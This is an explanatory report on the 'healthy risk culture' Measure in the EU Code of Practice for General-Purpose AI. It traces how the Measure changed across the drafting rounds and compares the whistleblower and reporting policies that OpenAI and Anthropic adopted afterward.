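# The "Healthy Risk Culture" Measure in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

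## The Code, Working Group 4 and the first draft of November 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and Measure 8.3 of that chapter commits the companies that sign it to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The Code does not define the phrase, but it roughly means that people in an organisation take risks seriously, talk about them openly, and can challenge a decision or report a concern without being punished.

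The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, contained no "Healthy Risk Culture" Measure. It covered whistleblowing and responsibility at the top of a company. The drafters could add a Measure on culture later because the AI Act contains very little about how an AI company should organise itself.

### What the AI Act requires, and what signing the Code does

The AI Act imposes duties on "providers", the companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's published answers on the rules, these duties apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, so they also cover American and Chinese developers. Providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others, for example because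 of their measured capabilities or number of users.

Article 55(1) of the Act, under the heading *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, lists four extra duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
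- track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties do not mention boards, whistleblowers or culture. Any rule on those subjects has to be based on the second duty, on the reasoning that a company cannot assess and reduce its risks properly if nobody is responsible for them or if staff keep bad news to themselves. That reasoning is plausible, but it is an inference from a broadly worded sentence.

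Legislators kept the wording broad because detailed rules would have dated quickly, and they left the detail to other instruments. In most EU product law, those instruments are harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standardisation bodies. A company that meets one is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for Article 55 when drafting of the Code began, so the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the Code as a bridge until standards arrive.

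Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing is therefore optional, but Article 55 still binds providers that don't sign. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of demonstrating compliance.

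In the preamble to the first draft, the drafters wrote that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the ...". According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, codes of practice likewise have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision that could have given the Code general validity across the EU. A published assessment that the Code is adequate is now enough.

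A signatory could therefore carry out every Measure and still breach Article 55, and neglecting a Measure does not by itself breach the Act. A Measure about culture matters legally only to the extent that a weak culture leaves a provider's systemic risks badly assessed or controlled.

### Working Group 4 and the drafting rounds

The AI Office organised the drafting, and outside experts wrote the text. After a call for participants in July 2024 and a public consultation that drew about 430 responses, nearly 1,000 people attended an online opening meeting on 30 September. The participants formed a plenary with four working groups, and the AI Office selected thirteen independent experts to lead the groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page from March 2025 describes this arrangement.

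Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The other three handled systemic risk: Working Group 2 covered how to identify and assess it, Working Group 3 covered technical measures against it, and Working Group 4 covered its governance. Governance concerned the company behind the model: who is responsible for the risks, who checks the work, and whom the company tells when something goes wrong. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4. Her vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

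In each round, the chairs wrote a draft, the AI Office published it, and participants commented at working group meetings or in writing, normally within two weeks. The chairs then revised the draft. Providers had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. Representatives of the member states followed the work through the AI Board, the body in which national governments coordinate on the Act. The AI Office published three drafts before the final text, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

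Unlike the committees that write European standards, the chairs did not need consensus, so they could insert or strengthen a provision such as Measure 8.3 over objections. They were also short of time, because the Act required a finished Code by early May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. Participants had until noon on 28 November to comment on the first draft. The chairs called that draft "light in detail" and warned that Measures might be added, removed or changed.

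### Risk culture before the Code

Risk culture is a much older idea than the Code, and bank supervisors have done the most to make it something an authority can examine. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, issued guidance on the subject in April 2014. In its announcement, the FSB called weaknesses in risk culture "a root cause of the global financial crisis" because they had led to compliance failures (FSB, 2014). The consultation version, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (FSB, 2013), also mentions the "London whale" affair, in which traders at JPMorgan lost some $6 billion, and the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. These are supervisors' judgements after the event, and nobody had measured how much of the damage was due to culture.

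By risk culture the FSB means an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. In a sound one, staff recognise new risks and pass them up the organisation in time for someone to act. The guidance groups the signs of a sound culture under four indicators, which the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists in its summary:

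- **Tone from the top:** the values that the board and senior managers set, and whether they live by them.
- **Accountability:** whether employees know what the firm expects of them and answer for the risks they take.
- **Effective communication and challenge:** whether people can voice differing views and question decisions.
- **Incentives:** whether pay and promotion reward sensible handling of risk.

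In a summary published two years earlier, the Institute of Risk Management (IRM, 2012), the professional body for risk managers, had similarly listed a consistent tone from the top, clear ownership of particular risks, and transparent and timely information about risk.

Safety-critical industries use a closely related term, "safety culture". An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident, and it later spread to fields such as aviation. People in these industries worry more about operators who see a fault and do not report it than about reckless profit-seeking.

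The later wording of Measure 8.3 closely resembles the FSB's four indicators, but this does not establish that the drafters took it from there. In the opening statement of the first draft, the chairs named as influences the literature on AI governance, international approaches, other EU codes such as the one on disinformation, and the expertise of working group members, but did not mention bank supervision. Anyone writing about speaking up and incentives in a risky business might arrive at similar indicators.

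The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) is also useful because it proposes a way to check risk culture, which is hard to observe. Supervisors look at how the board examines the firm's culture, whether the firm can define that culture and document what supports it, and whether it looks for gaps. They also consider how willing the firm is to write these things down. The guidance does not define a "target" culture. Supervisors do much of this work in conversations with directors and senior managers, and they aim to intervene before bad habits become established. To do this, they need to know the firm well and return to it often. The FSB acknowledged in 2014 that it still had to assess whether the attention to boards and risk governance was "paying off".

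### Whistleblowing: the Directive and Article 87

EU law already required one part of a risk culture, whistleblower protection. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned of through their work. It covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, board members, former staff and job applicants. Organisations with 50 or more workers must set up internal reporting channels. The directive bans retaliation, and if an employer dismisses or demotes a whistleblower after they report, the employer must prove that it had other, legitimate grounds.

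The Directive covers only the areas of EU law listed in its first chapter, *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*. These include financial services, product safety, nuclear safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, but not artificial intelligence. Article 87 of the AI Act, *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), fills this gap by applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

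The Commission stated that protection against retaliation would extend to reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office began enforcing the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The duties in Article 55 had applied since 2 August 2025, so for a year providers' staff could not report breaches of them with any assurance of protection. Some reports qualified earlier because they also concerned an area on the Directive's list. Karl Koch, who founded an initiative for AI whistleblowers, argued that product safety rules might cover certain AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

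Two limits remain. The first is that a directive works through the national law of the member states, so an engineer fired in California has a far weaker claim, if any, than a colleague in Dublin or Paris. Koch compared this to the United States, where regulators accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them. The second is that Article 87 covers infringements of the Act, and breaking a voluntary commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement. An employee who wants to report that managers disregard safety concerns must therefore have reasonable grounds to believe that this breaches a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

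### What the first draft contained

Eight of the first draft's 22 Measures, numbers 15 to 22, covered governance. Measure 15, on "systemic risk ownership", was the closest to what later became the commitment on responsibility and culture. Signatories would ensure adequate ownership of systemic risk at all levels of the organisation. They would allocate responsibility and resources for addressing the risks at executive level and for oversight at board level. The only example in the Measure was "establishing a risk committee" for board oversight.

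Measure 19, on whistleblowing, quoted Article 87 and committed signatories to setting up reporting channels and giving "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". Most of this repeated what the Directive already required or would soon require. The one concrete duty was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints, if one was in operation. The AI Office did not open its channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, until November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports, in any EU language, from people with a professional connection to a provider, and lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

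A few of the governance Measures depended on a risk culture, though none called for one. Under Measure 18, signatories would report near-misses as well as serious incidents to the AI Office, and a company learns of a near-miss mainly when an employee admits to it. Measure 16 provided for a yearly report to the board on whether the company was following its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. In this part of the draft, only Measure 17 explicitly mentioned non-retaliation, and it did so for outside researchers who test a model after release.

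These provisions fell short of the drafters' own standard. The drafters had planned three levels of text, with key performance indicators (KPIs) at the bottom as evidence of compliance, and wrote that the lower levels should be specific and hard to circumvent. They also wanted to avoid using proxy measures unnecessarily. Neither Measure 15 nor Measure 19 had any KPIs, and the drafters attributed such gaps in general to lack of time. A company could have met the text of Measure 15 by naming an executive and forming a committee, regardless of what either then did.

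The chairs attached open questions to both Measures. On Measure 15, they asked whether the requirements should vary with a provider's size or other characteristics, and whether the Code should give more or different examples of what counts as adherence. On Measure 19, they asked which other parts of the Whistleblower Directive to emphasize or clarify, and whether "additional whistleblowing measures" beyond existing law might be appropriate to help assess and mitigate systemic risk. Participants had two weeks to answer.

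## From encouragement to commitment: December 2024 to July 2025

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They also took comments and ran live polls at working group meetings in the week of 18 November. On 19 December, the AI Office published the second draft, which introduced the phrase "healthy risk culture". By July 2025, the chairs had changed promoting such a culture from a suggestion into something signatories promise to do. Over the same period, they removed every KPI and most of the detail on whistleblowing.

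### The second draft, December 2024

Commitment 14 of the second draft replaced the earlier Measure on systemic risk ownership. Signatories would allocate responsibilities and resources to the teams whose work may create systemic risk, to those who oversee and support the management of that risk, and to those who independently check that it is managed adequately. The KPIs linked this division to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines Model". Responsibility had to extend to the "management body", meaning a company's top decision-makers in both their executive and supervisory roles.

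In the final paragraph of Commitment 14, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) "encouraged" signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. It mentioned tone from the top, effective communication and challenge, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, including "rewards for cautious behaviour and internal flagging of risks". Three of the Financial Stability Board's four indicators for banks appear here almost word for word, although the draft cited only the internal auditors.

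A signatory could have ignored this paragraph without departing from the Code, because the drafters reserved "commit" for promises and used "encouraged" for optional steps, such as reporting near-misses. In explaining the changes, they wrote that they had added new KPIs and "voluntary measures", such as internal audit functions and a healthy risk culture, to address unnamed stakeholders' suggestions for robust oversight.

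The three KPIs for Commitment 14 did not measure culture:

- KPI 14.1 called for a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk function or, in a small company, one named executive with enough time and support.
- KPI 14.2 called for specific people at board level, such as a risk or audit committee, with access to the information they needed. In larger companies, an internal audit function would report directly to them.
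- KPI 14.3 called for the company's regular assessment of its own Framework to conclude that it had allocated responsibilities and resources appropriately.

A company whose engineers were afraid to contradict their managers could have met all three.

Whistleblowing had its own Commitment 18, with much more detail. Signatories with more than 50 employees would set up the channels and protections that the Whistleblower Directive requires. The drafters restated its main obligations, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, because a variety of stakeholders had asked them to. They only encouraged smaller companies to do the same. Six KPIs followed:

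- KPI 18.1: a written policy under which employees can report wrongdoing freely, anonymously and without fear of retaliation. It would explain which disclosures it protects, how the company investigates them, and where the protection stops in different jurisdictions.
- KPI 18.2: a description of how the company tells employees and others about the policy.
- KPI 18.3: training or other awareness work at least once a year.
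- KPI 18.4: anonymous internal channels, such as a hotline, specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk.
- KPI 18.5: a record of the AI-related reports received, sorted by type of concern.
- KPI 18.6: a record of how quickly the company first responded to each report and how long it took to act.

The AI Office could have compared the last two from year to year. But the drafters described all the KPIs as preliminary and asked participants to comment on them by 15 January 2025.

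### The third draft, March 2025

Participants made 336 submissions on the second draft. The AI Office published the third on 11 March, about three weeks later than planned. That draft contained 16 Commitments for providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

One of them, Commitment II.10, now had three parts: defining responsibilities, allocating resources, and "promoting a healthy risk culture". The third part was no longer optional. Measure II.10.3, in the separate Safety and Security document of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), set out the details. Signatories "shall promote a healthy risk culture" and ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a measured and balanced approach". Those people should not be inappropriately risk-seeking,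 risk-ignorant or risk-averse.

The Measure listed five "signs" of a healthy risk culture. Three came from the second draft: tone from the top, effective communication and challenge, and appropriate incentives. The incentives still included rewards for caution and for flagging risks. One new sign was that anonymous surveys find staff aware of reporting channels, familiar with the company's Framework and comfortable raising concerns. The other was that staff actively use internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. The new signs made this the first version of the text to cover how employees feel and behave as well as what managers do.

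The drafters also offered a way to prove compliance. A signatory would benefit from a presumption that it had fulfilled Measure II.10.3 if it adhered to either of two sets of existing guidance:

- certain clauses of ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, together with ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI;
- the "Govern 4" section of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the United States standards institute.

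The Measures on responsibilities and resources had similar shortcuts.

The drafters added these shortcuts because some stakeholders had found the responsibility Commitment too prescriptive and others had asked which existing standards would count. The first complaint arose partly because stakeholders read the KPIs as compulsory, which the drafters said they had never intended. The drafters therefore stated an overall goal and described several ways to meet it. They did not explain why promoting a healthy risk culture changed from an encouragement to a commitment, which is odd because the main complaint in that round was that the text demanded too much.

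The drafters removed KPIs from the whole Code and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version. For the Code as a whole, they said only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They gave a fuller reason, the misunderstanding about compulsory KPIs, only for the responsibility Commitment.

The text on whistleblowing shrank to a single sentence, Commitment II.13 on "non-retaliation protections", which had no Measures beneath it. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks from their models. They would also tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed.

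Stakeholders had warned that a summary of the Directive might diverge from the Directive itself and create legal ambiguity. Small companies and civil society groups still wanted the Code to mention it, so the drafters proposed moving the reference to a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation. Stakeholders had also objected that the Directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. In response, the drafters derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This is the clearest example in the drafting of a rule about how a company treats its staff being based directly on that duty.

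### Reactions to the third draft

The third draft was the last one participants could comment on, and the deadline was 30 March. Few of the published responses dealt with internal governance. The closest came from Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, who said that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft" and the whistleblower protections "seemingly stripped back". The whistleblower protections were plainly weaker than in the second draft, with its six KPIs, but it is more debatable whether they were weaker than in the first, which had offered little beyond the Directive and the mailbox.

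Other civil society groups had different priorities. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, protested that the drafters had made measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. In announcing its comments, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in Working Group 4, complained more broadly that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

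Industry was also mostly concerned with other provisions. The *Disruptive Competition Project*, a technology policy site, warned of "regulatory overreach" in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* (2025). A more detailed position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, drop near-miss reporting and remove the required qualifications for evaluation teams. It did not object to the provisions on risk culture or non-retaliation. One paper does not represent every provider, and companies could also raise objections in the survey and in their workshops with the chairs. Still, these published responses do not explain how the chairs then changed the two provisions.

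### Measure 8.3 and its seven indicators

The final Code came out two months after the Act's deadline. Its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), carries the names of the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three working groups on systemic risk. The chapter has ten Commitments, down from sixteen. Commitment 8 keeps the three parts of the old II.10, and Measure 8.3 contains the detail on culture.

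Its first sentence states the obligation. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The Measure then gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's Safety and Security Framework to staff.
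2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and can challenge them. An engineer who thinks a model is not ready for release, for instance, can say so to whoever decides.
3. Staff who assess or reduce systemic risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge the company's models without bias and to avoid excessive risks. A bonus that depended on launching a model on time would work against this.
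4. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use, and understand the Framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company informs workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and keeps the policy easy to find, for example on its website.
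7. The company does not retaliate against people who disclose information about systemic risks from its models. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. The person must have learned the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

A signatory does not have to satisfy all seven indicators. The chairs called them "examples" and joined them with "and/or", so a company could rely on some of them or on something not on the list. But its measures must be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A poster campaign that changed nothing would not meet this definition. The text leaves much to judgement in cases between that and a company that meets every indicator.

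The main changes since December 2024 were these:

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a healthy risk culture | Encouraged | Commitment | Commitment |
| Rewards for caution and for flagging risks | Mentioned as an incentive | Mentioned as an incentive | Absent |
| Protection against retaliation | Part of Commitment 18 | Separate Commitment II.13 | Seventh indicator |
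| Telling staff about an AI Office mailbox | Commitment | Yearly commitment | Absent |
| Route to a presumption of a healthy culture | None | ISO or NIST guidance | None |

The chairs summarized their changes to the Commitments in the third draft but not in the final Commitment 8, so the text does not explain the last changes. A company that rewards employees for flagging risks could cite the third indicator, which still refers to incentives, but the Code no longer suggests such rewards. The chairs also added the independence of risk staff, which none of the earlier passages on culture had mentioned.

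The sixth indicator concerns the company's own whistleblower policy. The first draft included a commitment to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox. That commitment remained through two revisions, but the final text omitted it, four months before the AI Office opened its reporting tool.

### Non-retaliation as an example

Under the third draft, a signatory that punished a worker for going to the AI Office would have broken a Commitment. Under the final text, the same conduct would be strong evidence that the signatory does not promote a healthy risk culture, since it is hard to see how a company could punish its whistleblowers and also promote openness about risk. But the signatory could cite its surveys, training and reporting channels to argue that it had fulfilled the Measure overall.

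The wording became broader in some respects. Commitment II.13 covered "any worker", while the seventh indicator covers any person who acquired the information through work-related activities for the company, which would include a former contractor. It also names forms of retaliation that are easy to disguise, such as a negative evaluation. It refers to people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and the grammar leaves unclear whether someone who goes to a newspaper qualifies. The indicator does not cover reports to a manager, although punishing someone for making one would conflict with the second and fourth indicators.

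For some employees, the seventh indicator is broader than Article 87. It applies to information about systemic risk whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and it has no geographical limit. An engineer in California who warned the AI Office about a dangerous but lawful model would fit the description, but the Measure does not give that engineer a right to sue.

In recital (d) of the chapter, signatories recognise that Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to" their obligations under the Whistleblower Directive, the national laws that implement it, and Article 87. The Measure therefore does not replace or weaken those obligations. A company to which the Directive applies must still acknowledge a report within seven days, even though Measure 8.3 sets no deadlines, and it cannot defend a retaliatory dismissal by arguing that non-retaliation is only an example in the Code. The recital proposed in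 the third draft listed the Directive's main obligations. The chairs left that list out of the final version, which removed the risk of a summary that diverged from the law.

### The contrast with Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, shows what a more definite commitment looks like. It includes a list of conditions, and a signatory that meets all of them, as appropriate for its models' risks, benefits from a presumption that it has fulfilled the Measure:

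- A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body, is responsible for overseeing how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing the risks these create, and they assign narrower responsibilities to the managers below them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and has no responsibility for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk.
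- Someone such as the head of internal audit is responsible for assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate, with support from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

Small companies can meet simpler versions of these conditions. The AI Office could check much of the list by reading an organisation chart, a committee's terms of reference and a few job descriptions, but it would still have to judge whether the arrangements suit the risks.

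The culture Measure has no such list. The chairs removed the ISO and NIST routes to the presumption from all three Measures under Commitment 8. Only Measure 8.1 had another route, which they kept. Recital (d) says only that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the chapter's provisions. Measure 8.2, on resources, has no presumption either, but it does specify that companies must allocate people, money, information and computing power.

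A company that meets all seven indicators has a good argument that it has fulfilled Measure 8.3, but the text does not guarantee that the AI Office will agree. The AI Office can look beyond the seven examples, but it cannot point to a missing item when it thinks a company's culture is poor.

### The chairs' call for a whistleblower channel

On the day of publication, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) page. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and acknowledged that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and work within "challenging legal constraints". They did not say which provisions the trade-offs and constraints had affected.

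The chairs identified whistleblower protection as a gap that the Code had not closed. Because of "the limitations of current legal protections", they recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI. They said people who used it should have the same rights as those who report to the national authorities designated under the Directive, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public, and clarity about when they may disclose trade secrets. They also asked for anonymous communication and for the AI Office to publicise the channel, a task that their final text no longer gave to companies.

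## What companies put in place: August 2025 to July 2026

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which commits it to Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also not on the list, nor is the American chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops its own models. The chapter matters in practice for only a few signatories, because most of them do not make models with systemic risk.

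The signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the members discussed the monitoring of models after release, web crawlers, and clauses that let a company change its safety approach when competitors release riskier models. The published account, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, does not mention risk culture.

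The best public evidence of how companies have responded to Measure 8.3 is in their own safety frameworks and whistleblower policies. It is hard to tell how many of these arrangements the Code caused. Some are older than the Code, and companies adopted others partly in response to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers.

### Culture in the safety frameworks

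METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template for companies writing a Framework under the Code. METR wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, last updated on 18 November 2025, from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. Section 6.3, "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", follows sections on responsibilities and resources, as in the Code. In the template's summary, the developer commits to promoting such a culture but names no procedure for doing so. Companies may copy the text freely, although METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent what METR would recommend without regulation.

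The template also helps to explain why real frameworks contain so little about culture. METR marked which passages came from Measure 1.1 of the Code, which specifies what a Framework must contain. That measure includes a general requirement to describe how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, which METR interpreted as covering Commitments 2 to 6. It classed processes related to the later Commitments, including the one on culture, as additions. On this reading, a signatory must promote a healthy risk culture but does not have to describe in its Framework how it does so.

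OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is consistent with that reading. It is both the company's framework under the California law and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It contains nothing on risk culture, staff surveys or retaliation. The closest it comes is listing "employee escalation" among the ways the company may discover a safety incident. Its chapter on responsibility gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, which falls under Measure 8.1. Since this is only a summary, the version for the AI Office may contain more.

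OpenAI also left risk culture out of a broader account of its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which it published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. To show how OpenAI had strengthened its practices in line with the EU rules, the document cites testing before release, published reports on its models, outside testers, and its two safety frameworks. It does not mention whistleblowing either, even though OpenAI had published a detailed whistleblower policy in January.

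Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework describes protocols that complement Google's other safety practices and address severe risks from powerful models. Google's rules on reporting misconduct are in a separate document, the Google Code of Conduct, which applies to the whole company and is not specific to AI.

Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", according to Anthropic's transparency page. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and its governance section includes several specific promises about how staff can raise concerns.

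### Channels for raising concerns

OpenAI opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in April 2024, more than a year before the final Code. It first published its whistleblower policy that October, after what Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls a damaging public row. The current Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) dated 12 January, divides reports into "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns" and treats them differently:

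| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional violation of an AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| Acknowledgement | Target of 2 business days | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | Update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
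| Possible result | A finding that someone broke a law or policy, and discipline | Referral to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some types of case, after 30 to 45 days | None described |

The procedures for misconduct are concrete, and their deadlines are shorter than those in the Whistleblower Directive. But the concerns most relevant to Measure 8.3, such as an engineer's fear that a model is unsafe, usually fall outside these procedures. OpenAI states that its review of such concerns "is not considered a formal investigation". The purpose of the review is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

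This is defensible because an engineer who doubts a safety test is not accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and experts often disagree about such tests. But Compliance can close a concern by concluding that the appropriate people have already decided the matter. The policy does not let the employee take the concern directly to the board committee, even if those people are the problem.

Anthropic makes more commitments, but they cover a narrower class of reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can report possible breaches of that policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (the person in charge of implementing the policy) and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one recipient must be a board member. The company commits to investigating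 promptly, recording its findings and updating the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

These rules do not cover dangers that the policy fails to address. For those, Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The company revised its internal reporting rules in February 2026 and published them on 24 March. According to Anthropic's changelog, the revision added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help people who are unsure whether a concern is serious enough to report.

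Other companies disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a safety index that compares AI developers, OpenAI said its whistleblower policy was public, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not. Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since published its rules on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A private policy may satisfy the sixth indicator in Measure 8.3 if employees can find it easily, but outsiders cannot check its terms.

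### Protection from retaliation

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit retaliation. OpenAI's definition includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone or singling them out for negative treatment, and the company threatens discipline "up to and including termination". However, the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The seventh indicator in Measure 8.3 mentions negative evaluations as a form of retaliation, and a manager who wanted to punish an employee could easily present a bad review as honest feedback.

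Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first. The policy names several American authorities, including the California Attorney General, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. An appendix covers EU countries where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. It extends protection to everyone the Whistleblower Directive covers and explains when the law may protect someone who goes to the media. The appendix refers to "competent national or EU authorities" but does not name the AI Office.

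Trade secrets may still be an obstacle. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the revised policy that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who wants to warn the public about a model may find it hard to tell which disclosures are protected.

Anthropic likewise promises to protect people who report breaches of its policy. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may disclose that the clause exists. These promises about contracts are easier to check than a general ban on retaliation, because a breach would be visible in the contract.

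It is less certain how much these promises protect employees in practice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies commonly employ people "at will", which generally leaves managers free to dismiss them. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. An internal channel alone is therefore weak evidence that employees can use it safely. The finding does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since far more people may report internally.

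AIWI also had questions about Anthropic's first published policy. Anthropic described internal reports about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected, and AIWI asked what the legal basis was. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance with the reporting policy through internal and external reviews, but noted that the company had not explained what it would measure.

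### Leadership, challenge and independence

The documents' statements about leadership are mostly intentions. OpenAI expects its managers to "listen thoughtfully", pass concerns on promptly, and create an environment in which people feel safe speaking up. This matches the first two indicators well, but the policy does not describe how the company checks whether managers meet these expectations. OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether colleagues made it in good faith and after meaningful debate. Depending on the manager, this could encourage a fair hearing or discourage employees from objecting.

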